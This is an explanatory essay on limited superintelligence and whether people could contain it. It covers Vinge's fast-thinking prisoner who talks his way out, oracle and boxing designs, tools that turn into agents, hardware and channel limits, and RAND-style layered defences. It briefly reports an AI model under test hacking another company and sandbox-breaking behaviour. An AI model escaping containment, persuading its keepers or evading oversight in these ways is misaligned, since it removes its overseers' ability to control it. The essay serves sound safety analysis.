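# Limited superintelligence and whether humans could contain it

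## What do limited superintelligence, full superintelligence and containment mean?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields. Containment means keeping an AI's effects on the world within bounds that people set and can enforce, whatever the AI's goals are. Writers on AI have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether people could contain a superintelligence. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thought people could surround the machine with rules or physical barriers, examine what it produced and use the results safely. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge disagreed, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

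The dispute has since become practical. In September 2026 CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported that an AI model under test at OpenAI had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that two US legislators planned a bill to ban superintelligence. But people who argue about containment often mean different things by "superintelligence", "limited" and "possible", and some of their disagreement disappears once they define these terms.

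### Definitions of superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave one of the earliest definitions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he described an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human ability would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

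Good also saw the problem of control. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular, because asking the machine how to control it helps only if it already cooperates.

The best-known modern definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's "virtually all" is a little weaker than Good's "all", so a machine that was worse than humans at writing poetry could still qualify. Both definitions concern only ability, so a machine could satisfy either one while running in a locked room with no network connection.

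Definitions differ over whom the machine has to outperform. I. J. Good compared it with any single person. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a petition to halt superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, gave CBS News a far more demanding example of an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together. He said this would certainly count as superintelligence, which doesn't rule out less capable systems.

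The choice of definition matters a good deal for containment because an organisation would guard a superintelligence, rather than one person. The organisation would have a large staff, computers, a power switch and probably other AI systems to help. A machine could surpass every individual scientist without exceeding the organisation's ability to notice and prevent what it does. That machine would be a superintelligence by Good's definition but not by Tegmark's.

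### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum wiki). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

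Vinge had made a similar distinction two decades earlier. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in more than speed. To explain the difference, he asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to one human insight. He admitted that he could not say exactly what strong superhumanity would be like.

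Vinge thought that even the weak kind of superintelligence would escape. He imagined a person confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, whose captors think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the captors' time. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think.

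A ratio of a million has some basis in hardware. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, puts digital components at ten million times the speed of neurons, and communication between them at about two million times the speed of signals in the brain. But these figures describe individual components, and a machine may need many operations for a single step of reasoning. Vinge's example also has a gap, because faster thinking doesn't increase the number of messages the captors read or the number of experiments the prisoner can run on them. The prisoner might have a thousand years to compose each sentence and still have only a few sentences to send. Whether that is enough depends on how predictable the captors are, and Vinge gave no argument about that.

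Collectives have different weaknesses. *Superintelligence 5* notes that adding minds helps only with tasks that can be split into parallel parts, and the minds working on them must spend effort communicating. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only slightly sooner than one. A commenter on the guide claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and the thread did not settle the matter. If organisation is the bottleneck, a million copies of a good AI researcher might be much less than a million times as productive as one. Guards could also monitor communication within a collective, and perhaps cut it off.

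Quality is the hardest of the three to guard against, at least in principle. People can estimate what a faster human or a larger team might try because they know what humans try, but they cannot list the options open to a mind that is as much smarter than humans as humans are than dogs.

Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. According to the guide's summary, each is directly good at different tasks, but all three therefore have the same "indirect reach". A fast mind with enough time could design a qualitatively better one, as in Good's argument. A system with only one of these advantages therefore stays that way only if something prevents it from building its successor, such as a lack of skill at designing AI or a lack of access to the computers it would need.

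### Two senses of "limited"

"Limited superintelligence" and "full superintelligence" have no agreed definitions. One workable definition is that a full superintelligence is far beyond humans in all fields, can act on its own and has no imposed bounds on its growth. A limited one exceeds human ability in important respects but has a bound on its domain, its autonomy (how far it chooses and carries out actions without human direction), its resources, its access to the world, or its lead over humans.

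That list mixes two kinds of limit. Limits on domain or margin make the system less able. It might surpass every chemist and know nothing of law, or do everything only slightly better than the best people. Limits on autonomy, resources and access make the system less free to act, however able it is. By Bostrom's definition, a machine that excels only at chemistry is not a superintelligence, while one that is limited only in its freedom to act still is.

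Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has used both senses. His essay *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI* describes superintelligence as the point at which AI exceeds human performance at all tasks, which is a matter of ability. According to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he described it on a podcast as a system that can improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently of human control, which is largely a matter of freedom. His preferred alternative, the "humanist superintelligence" described in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, draws on both senses.

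Real products show each kind of limit. NDTV Profit describes a Microsoft medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of complex cases, against roughly 20% for human doctors. Suleyman counts this as superintelligence-level performance within a defined domain. The system is limited by ability, so nobody has to stop it from writing malicious software if it has no skill at it. Claude Fable 5.2 is limited by safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Both therefore have the same underlying skills, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

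| | People restrict what it can do | Nobody restricts what it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far beyond people in all fields | A sealed machine that only answers questions | Full superintelligence |
| Beyond people in some fields, or by a small margin | A chemistry system whose answers experts vet | A research agent at large on the internet |

Limits on ability and limits on freedom can fail in different ways. A limit on ability is part of the system itself, so a thief who copies the chemistry system gets one that still lacks legal knowledge. That limit can weaken, however, if the system learns or if someone trains it further. A restriction on freedom usually depends on the system's surroundings, and it ends when someone steals the model, misconfigures the barrier or decides that the barrier is too burdensome.

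If "full" includes freedom from imposed bounds, then nobody can contain a full superintelligence, because a contained one no longer counts as full. This is true by definition, so it is not evidence about what people could do with a real machine. The substantive question is whether people could keep a system with the abilities of a full superintelligence, shown in the top row of the table, in the left-hand column.

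### Containment and alignment

In a post on 7 January 2026, Suleyman argued for separating containment from alignment, which means making an AI's aims agree with what people intend. He complained that people often discuss the two together. NDTV Profit reports that he described containment as the ability to set boundaries on an AI system, restrict its agency and enforce constraints. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote, and he compared alignment without enforceable limits to "asking nicely".

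By definition, containment must hold "whatever the AI aims at". A sandbox (an isolated computing environment) contains an AI, friendly or hostile, if it would hold against a determined attempt to escape. If the AI stays inside only because it has no interest in leaving, it is not contained. Because containment is a claim about the worst case, it is hard to demonstrate by watching a system behave well. The definition also concerns the AI's effects, so a contained AI might work on the open internet if people could reliably block or reverse everything it did there outside the bounds.

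Fable's safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block high-risk requests, count as containment because they are meant to work whether or not the underlying model would comply. Rules built into the machine's mind are harder to classify. Vinge treated them as a second form of confinement, alongside the physical kind, and gave Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as an example. But a rule that works by shaping what the machine tries to do is closer to alignment, and if the training that installed it went wrong, there is no separate safeguard to stop the machine.

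Suleyman says containment has to come before alignment. The argument for this order is that people make mistakes in alignment and need to survive them long enough to notice. But Good's remark about docility suggests that controlling a much stronger mind may require that mind's help. Containment has to work every time against a hostile superintelligence, but only has to catch occasional errors from a mostly well-aligned one. Alignment and containment therefore look more like partial substitutes than stages, because people have to rely more on containment when they have less confidence in an AI's aims.

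Containment also does not guarantee a good outcome, because the people who set the bounds in the definition may set them badly or selfishly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, warned in a post quoted by CBS News that companies that succeeded in controlling superintelligences would have created an extreme concentration of power.

### Three readings of "theoretically possible"

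Someone who says that containment is theoretically possible may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that no mathematical theorem or physical law rules it out. A stronger claim is that some set of barriers and procedures would contain the machine if people followed it exactly. The strongest is that people could build and maintain such a system, given their real budgets, rivalries and lapses of attention.

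If people could build and maintain a working containment arrangement, then such an arrangement exists, and if one exists, nothing forbids containment. The reverse does not follow. Each claim also needs different evidence. An impossibility proof would refute the claim that nothing forbids containment, but the lack of such a proof does not provide a design. Showing that some arrangement would work requires a particular design and an analysis of the attacks on it. Whether people would maintain it is mostly a question about economics and institutions.

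Consider a superintelligence in a sealed vault with its own power supply. Once a week a committee passes in a yes-or-no question, and the machine lights one of two lamps. The committee receives at most 52 bits of information a year, less than a computer normally uses to store a seven-letter word. No known theorem rules out such a vault. Suppose it would hold. The firm that paid for the machine owns the most capable mind on Earth but gets only 52 answers a year from it. A rival connects a similar machine to the internet, lets it write software and direct laboratories, and wins the first firm's customers.

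Vinge argued that rules of conduct strict enough to be safe would produce a device clearly inferior to the unfettered versions, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. The same argument applies to the vault. If Vinge is right, the owner would have to loosen the restrictions or go out of business. Containment would then be possible in principle, but people could not sustain it, even if the vault had no flaws.

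The premise about competition is the weak point because it depends on what rivals are free to do. A treaty or a monopoly could in principle remove the competitive pressure. Vinge doubted this too. He thought laws against such technology would merely ensure that someone else got it first, but he had no special evidence for this political forecast.

Containment also has to last a long time, probably in many places, so even a small yearly risk of failure can grow into a large one over decades. Suppose that each site holding a superintelligence has a chance *p* per year of a lapse bad enough to let it out, and that lapses are independent. The chance that *n* sites get through *t* years without such a lapse is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With *p* at 1%, a single site has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, and ten sites have less than a 1% chance of all lasting that long. The 1% is invented, and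 guards who learn from near misses would lower it over time.

Vinge objected to two of these claims in his essay. He used the example of the prisoner in the house to argue that no physical arrangement would work, and he argued that competition would stop people from keeping strict rules in force. Neither argument proves that containment is impossible, and answering one does not answer the other.

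### Where the AI of late 2026 stands

Current AI is beyond most experts in some fields and below them in others, so it meets neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's releases from the three big US developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the theory of black holes. For one of them, the model completed, largely on its own, a calculation from 2003 that had been too laborious to finish, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September model. The company also said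 that this model likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Franzen reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). The developers made these claims about their own models, but they also report weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra answered only 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts, by OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September that AI systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities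 of humans. Her view fits the lapses of judgment better than it fits the mathematical results. The November models probably belong at the lower edge of limited superintelligence, and for now their uneven ability limits them at least as much as any barrier that people have put around them.

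## How could a superintelligence be built or run with limits?

A limited superintelligence would need bounds that its builders chose and kept in place as the system improved. Today's models also have gaps in their abilities, but nobody designed those gaps, and developers are working to close them. Builders could limit the fields a superintelligence works in, its freedom to act, its hardware, its knowledge or its channels to the outside world. Most published proposals combine several of these limits, and nearly all of them sacrifice some usefulness.

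### Domain

In his essay for Microsoft AI on "humanist superintelligence", Suleyman proposes a series of systems that each address a specific problem, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. He says that these would pose less severe alignment and containment challenges than a single system designed to beat all humans at all tasks. People guarding a focused system would have fewer kinds of misbehaviour to watch for, and experts in its field could test what it produced. For example, doctors could test a treatment it proposed in a clinical trial, as they already do with other new treatments.

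A general AI's skills are hard to limit separately because they overlap. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* (2017) that a general AI has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so a designer can't simply set the two at different levels. Both draw on the same knowledge of mechanics. Similarly, a system that knows enough chemistry to design medicines knows a good deal about poisons. To remove one ability cleanly, a designer would have to know how the system's internal processes divide, and a wrong guess could leave the ability in place or damage a different one.

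Microsoft's medical system has this problem too. Suleyman calls it an orchestrator, meaning a program that coordinates other AI models. In Microsoft's 2025 tests, it used general-purpose language models to do a narrow job.

Suleyman's domains are also wide. His energy domain includes new materials, batteries, power grids, carbon removal and fusion. Another example is an AI companion that helps everyone who wants one to learn and cope with daily life. It would have to understand people well, which is one of the abilities a cautious designer would most like to leave out. But Suleyman also wants "real restrictions on autonomy", so his proposal doesn't depend on the domain limit alone.

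Builders could cover many fields with many narrow services instead of one large system. Each service would be easier to inspect, but together they might be as general as the large system, and their safety would depend on who controlled the connections between them.

### Autonomy

Yudkowsky proposed limiting autonomy with a task-directed AGI, which follows a series of human orders that can each be completed with limited effort and resources. Bostrom called such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an order to paint all cars pink. The system should paint the cars and stop, rather than fill every place it can reach with pink cars.

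A superintelligence might keep working because its goal always rewards more effort. A system that maximises the probability that every car is pink always has more to do. It could check the cars again, guard them against repainting, or destroy the world's supply of blue paint, and each step would raise the probability slightly. According to *Task (AI goal)*, a page from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, a bounded goal should allow no series of plans that use more and more effort and keep scoring better. An order to reach 99% probability within a fixed budget would meet this condition, provided that a plan reaching 99.9% scored no higher.

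The Alignment Forum's page *Task AGI* lists several advantages of this design. The system can ask its users questions before and during a job, and it needs only as much power as the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. People may also find it easier to describe a safe way to cure cancer than to write down everything they value. Yudkowsky summarizes the approach to limits as "don't run the search". A system that never looks for dangerous plans is safer than one that looks for them and has to reject them every time.

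Even an AI with a bounded goal can contain subprocesses that have no bounds. Arbital describes an enchanted broomstick with a properly bounded task, and warns that a subprocess inside it might still try to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible", with nothing to make it stop when the task ends. Yudkowsky adds that greater resources and intelligence help with so many tasks that designers would have to suppress the tendency to acquire them throughout the system. *Task AGI* estimates that building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

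The same page warns of moral hazard. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are developing it, before they have any special power over others. A genie carries out whatever order comes next, so its owners face temptation for as long as they use it.

### Hardware and speed

Limits on hardware are attractive because people can count chips and measure how fast they run. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) extends this idea to "artificial stupidity", which means deliberately limiting a machine to human performance at a task. Programmers already do this when they make chatbots mistype, or make video game enemies miss their first shot so that the player notices the attack.

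Trazzi and Yampolskiy based their limits for a general AI on estimates of what the human brain can do. People can hold about seven items in working memory, so the machine's short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to material in its long-term store. People take longer to make more complex choices, so the machine would have to as well. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes as compressed text and a machine with constant access to all of it might be superintelligent in quality. They thought 10 megabytes might be enough.

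Those numbers look odd now that language models exist. A model with a hundred billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, ten times the limit. The rule would forbid most of the capable general systems people currently know how to build.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also listed fourteen human biases that might make a machine safer. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, would keep it from planning a successful takeover. Functional fixedness, the habit of seeing only an object's usual purpose, would keep it from hacking anything. But a bias that ruined the machine's plans for a takeover would probably also ruin its useful plans, such as those for a hospital. They also advise caution because some of these biases lead to irrational behaviour.

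They also acknowledge larger weaknesses. Evolution didn't necessarily give the brain the best possible algorithms, so a machine with better ones might get far more done with the same number of operations per second. A machine could also think at human speed and still be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking. A general intelligence might not work at all under such heavy constraints. They also say that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from this design, so artificial stupidity is a way to avoid having a superintelligence and offers little to someone who wants to use one.

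In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes building the limits into the chips. Many phones already have hardware that accepts only approved system software, and he suggests similar features for the specialised chips that run advanced AI. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could run a model no faster than a set speed. It could also require a new licence after each batch of computation, so that whoever issued the licences could switch a model off by withholding the next one. Aguirre chooses hardware because software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while advanced chips are scarce and very hard to make.

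A speed limit of this kind directly addresses Vinge's example of a fast-thinking prisoner. It would do much less to contain a system that thinks better rather than just faster, and a cap on total computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Hardware limits also last only as long as someone wants to keep them. A contract with OpenAI once capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025), but the arrangement was changing by the time Microsoft announced its superintelligence team.

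### Knowledge

Builders could also keep a system from learning things that would make it dangerous. *Task AGI* describes a "behaviorist genie", which might understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology but would model human minds barely or not at all. Deceiving people usually requires knowing something about what they believe and expect, so a system without a model of human minds would be poor at it.

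A broader version of this idea separates a system's ability to learn from its knowledge. Builders could start with a system that learns extremely well but knows very little, give it only the material a job needs, and return it to its original state afterwards so that it carries nothing over to the next job.

Limiting what a system knows may fail because a good learner can work out what was left out. A physics library written by people contains their names, disputes, mistakes and choices of example, which reveal something about them. Ignorance also makes a system less useful. A medical system with no model of human minds might design an excellent drug but be unable to explain why patients stop taking it.

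The philosopher David Chalmers proposed an extreme version of this approach in a 2009 talk. According to the blog report *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he thought the most plausible route to AI far beyond human level was simulated evolution inside a virtual world that people create and monitor. He suggested making that world "leakproof" by giving the minds in it no "red pills" (a reference to the film *The Matrix*), meaning no information that would reveal that their world was a simulation.

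### Channels to the world

A leakproof world must also let nothing out. As Chalmers recognised in *The Singularity* (2010), a system that nobody can observe is safe but useless. To be useful, a system must have some effect on people, so they must at least be able to observe it, and anything they observe has already leaked out.

If people let the machine give only *n* yes-or-no answers, it can send one of 2^*n* possible messages, so the channel carries at most *n* bits.

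| What people let out | Bits | Possible messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| A page of ordinary English | about 3,000 | about 10^900 |

The last row assumes a page of 3,000 characters, each carrying about one bit because English is quite predictable. A machine that could fill the page with any sequence of characters could send several times as much information.

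If the boxed system can send out no bits, there is only one possible message, so the people outside act exactly as they would if the box were empty, which makes this the safe and useless system Chalmers describes.

A narrow channel is useful for choosing among options that people already have. A chemist with a numbered list of a million candidate drugs could ask for the number of the best one, one binary digit at a time, and identify it after twenty answers. But twenty bits can't convey the recipe for a molecule that isn't on the list, or a computer program of any significant size. To get an invention, people need something more like a full page, which has far more room for a hidden instruction or for persuasion.

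The chemist can make the narrow channel safer by removing dangerous substances from the list beforehand. Checking a million entries is a lot of work, and a hostile machine would pick the most harmful substance left.

Counting bits also has limits as a measure of safety. If an officer asks whether the missile on the radar is real, a one-bit answer could start a war, because the effect of an answer depends on what people have decided to do when they hear it. The count is easy to get wrong, too. If the machine can decline to answer any of the twenty questions, each question has three possible outcomes, and the number of possible messages rises from about a million to about 3.5 billion.

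The best-known proposal for a narrow channel is the oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They examined various ways to control one and found considerable difficulties even with this restricted design. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

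An oracle is dangerous partly because it still has something to optimise. The Alignment Forum's page *Oracle AI* reports the objection that picking the few correct beliefs out of a vast number of possible ones is itself an optimisation process with a goal. Designers therefore have to get the goal right. A system scored on giving correct answers could steer its users towards easy questions. If its answers had enough influence, it could also make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. This doesn't show that an oracle would try to break out, since a chess program also optimises and doesn't try to escape.

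People can allow long answers and keep most of the protection when they can check those answers. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the result. Software can also check a mathematical proof written in a suitable format, so nobody has to trust the machine that found it. Most answers people would want from a superintelligence are harder to check. Nobody can confirm by calculation that an economic policy will work or that a drug will have no side effects in twenty years.

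### Would a limited system stay limited?

Because each of these limits can fail separately, Aguirre proposes that nobody build a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His rule allows a highly intelligent chess engine to choose its own moves, because it can only play chess. It also allows a system that answers difficult questions on any subject, if people decide what to do with the answers. The rule permits machines that far exceed people in some respects, but it works only if a system with two of these properties doesn't acquire the third.

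Autonomy is probably the easiest of the three to add. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a tool and an agent differ in one step of a program. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result. A tool then displays the action for a person to consider, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can set almost any software to work as a tool. But because the last step is separate, anyone with access to the program can also replace "display" with "carry out".

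The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and expects people to make that change, because agents are worth more money and can also become more intelligent. The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a human reviewer accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can therefore at most double its speed, while a rival with no overseer doesn't face that limit.

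The human overseer may also stop being much help. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern argues that choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can select the data it studies, decide how long to work on each problem and choose its next experiment. Similarly, a clinical trial that adapts to early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except answering. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

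That last argument is weaker than it may seem, because it doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is. Language models acquired much of their skill by predicting fixed collections of text that they didn't choose, which is about as tool-like as training gets. If most of a system's intelligence can come from this kind of training, a company that sold only tools might not fall far behind on ability, though it could still lose its customers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want that. The page also argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

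A tool AI could recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. The essay *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a capable tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. The AI needs no hidden goal to propose this, because it is a good answer to the question. The owner could exclude such plans from the start, but would then have to accept a worse one.

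The philosopher Karim Jebari and his co-author Joakim Lundborg are more optimistic about limits. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2019), they argue that a specialised system cannot become a general agent by improving itself. They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. They use "desire" very broadly, for a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about a certain result, so even a thermostat has one. Contact with the world can correct an agent's beliefs but can't supply new desires, which have to come from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

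Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. The desire to make paperclips is productive because a machine that had it would also come to want to play chess if it believed that beating someone would lead to more paperclips. AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human, has only the desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. This can lead it to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to want to find more opponents, however good it becomes. If this is right, greater intelligence does not remove a limit that comes from narrow goals.

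*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* objects that this account can't explain where a system's first desire comes from. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts an AI's parameters during training, can give an AI that begins with no goals the goal of winning the video game StarCraft. Whether the system acquired that goal by itself or got it from outside depends on whether the optimiser counts as part of the system. The reply argues that a complex enough training environment could produce general agency in the same way.

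How much this objection matters depends on how the system is trained. AlphaZero trained only on board games, and it is hard to see how that could have produced general agency. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people with all sorts of goals, and Gwern observed that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after training on text alone. Jebari and Lundborg's argument is convincing for AlphaZero but gives little assurance about language models.

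Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could build a general agent. They describe an imaginary "Iron Ore AI", whose makers think it is a specialised machine for producing pig iron. But its goal is so broad that, as it grows more intelligent, it plans to clear away towns that stand on iron ore. Jebari and Lundborg think people are unlikely to build such a sophisticated machine unless they want a general agent.

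Gwern's argument is about what people will choose to build, while Jebari and Lundborg's is about what a machine can become by itself, so both could be correct. If they are, a company could build a narrow system that would stay narrow as long as the company didn't change it, and still face the competitive pressure that Vinge described.

Suleyman concedes in his own essay that less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely. Even so, he told Semafor that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman calls the possible advantage of less safe systems a collective action problem and says that solving it will require coordination between companies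 and governments. He does not say what Microsoft would do if its rivals refused to coordinate.

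## What could no superintelligence do, however capable?

The laws of physics and the theorems of mathematics limit every machine, however intelligent. Some security researchers hope to build safeguards on these limits because nobody can remove them. Builders can remove any limit they impose themselves, and a company under pressure from its rivals may want to. A safeguard based on physics or mathematics works only if the limit is real and would obstruct the AI's dangerous plans.

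### The RAND argument

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, written in 2025 for RAND, an American think tank, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that a superintelligence would have to "operate within the constraints of computation, information theory, and physics", so people might be able to design defences around those constraints. They say this hypothesis still needs testing.

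Vermeer and Heitzenrater take their method from security engineering. Engineers start with security primitives, basic building blocks that each rest on a fact of mathematics or physics. A protocol specifies how the primitives work together, and working practices keep the protocol usable for the people who follow it. Engineers then judge the whole design against a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want people to treat superintelligence as one more threat model, with extraordinary but bounded abilities.

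Limits on what any superintelligence could do may come from computation, information and physical action. Some problems take too many steps for any computer to finish. Some messages don't contain the information an attacker wants. And a program can't affect the outside world without some physical route to it.

In one example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan starts out able to find stored keys and ends up able to invent new physics, and Alice and Bob add defences as it improves. They move their keys offline, where an intruder on the network can't reach them. They put up Faraday shielding, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio waves, because computers give off faint signals as they work. They switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a very old method of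 encryption that uses a long random key.

Each of these layers makes the attack take more time, computing power or energy and raises the chance that somebody notices it, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't claim that the layers would stop AIvan for ever. They recognise that AIvan could get round them by influencing Alice or Bob directly, and they suggest requiring several people to authorise a sensitive action.

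The value of a delay depends on how quickly people act. If an attacker needs time *B* to break through and defenders need time *N* to notice and time *R* to respond, the defence works when *B* > *N* + *R*. An attacker that thinks faster shortens *B*, while *N* and *R* stay about the same if they depend on human guards. Physical limits help because they can set a minimum for *B* that no amount of thinking reduces.

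*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to the report, interprets RAND as claiming that people could harden the world against a superintelligence, however smart it became. Delaying a superintelligence, making it use more resources and detecting it would achieve much less than that. How much less depends on which limits have been proven and which are only conjectures.

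### A limit with a proof

A one-time pad is a list of random letters that two people share in advance. To encrypt a message, Alice adds one letter of the pad to each letter of the message, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and starting again at A after Z. Suppose her message is ATTACK and the next six letters of the pad are QVMXJR. She sends QOFXLB, and Bob subtracts the same six letters to recover ATTACK.

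AIvan intercepts QOFXLB and tries every possible pad. The pad QVMXJR turns it into ATTACK, and NKATYY turns it into DEFEND. Every other six-letter message also has exactly one pad that produces it. There are 26^6 six-letter pads, about 309 million, and all of them were equally likely when Alice drew hers. AIvan's search therefore returns every possible six-letter message once, with nothing to show which one Alice sent.

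The same reasoning gives a general proof. For any message *m* and encrypted text *c*, both *n* letters long, exactly one pad turns *m* into *c*, so the probability of seeing *c* given *m* is 26^(−*n*), whatever *m* is. By Bayes' rule, seeing *c* therefore does not change the probability of *m*. AIvan learns nothing from the encrypted text except the message's length. The mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949, and it holds however intelligent the attacker is and however much computing power it has.

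The proof holds only if the pad is random, secret and as long as the message, and Alice never reuses it. If she encrypts two messages with the same pad, AIvan can subtract one encrypted text from the other. The pad cancels out, leaving the difference between the messages, which is often enough to work out both. Soviet agencies reused pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of their traffic. New physics could not refute the theorem, but it might show that the process that generated the pad was predictable, or let AIvan read the pad through a wall.

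Secrecy also doesn't prevent tampering. Without knowing the pad beforehand, AIvan can guess that the message is ATTACK, subtract ATTACK from the intercepted text, add DEFEND and forward the result. If the guess is right, Bob will decrypt the message as DEFEND. Alice and Bob can add a code that exposes almost any forgery, but it uses up more of their shared secret.

The mathematics of the pad has a more direct use in containment. Suppose connecting a sealed AI to the internet requires a secret code. One official holds a random string of letters, and another holds the code with that string added to it. Each half on its own is completely random, so an AI that obtained only one would learn nothing about the code. Vermeer and Heitzenrater mention such shared-secret schemes as a defence against an AI that wins over one of its keepers.

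### Limits that rest on conjecture

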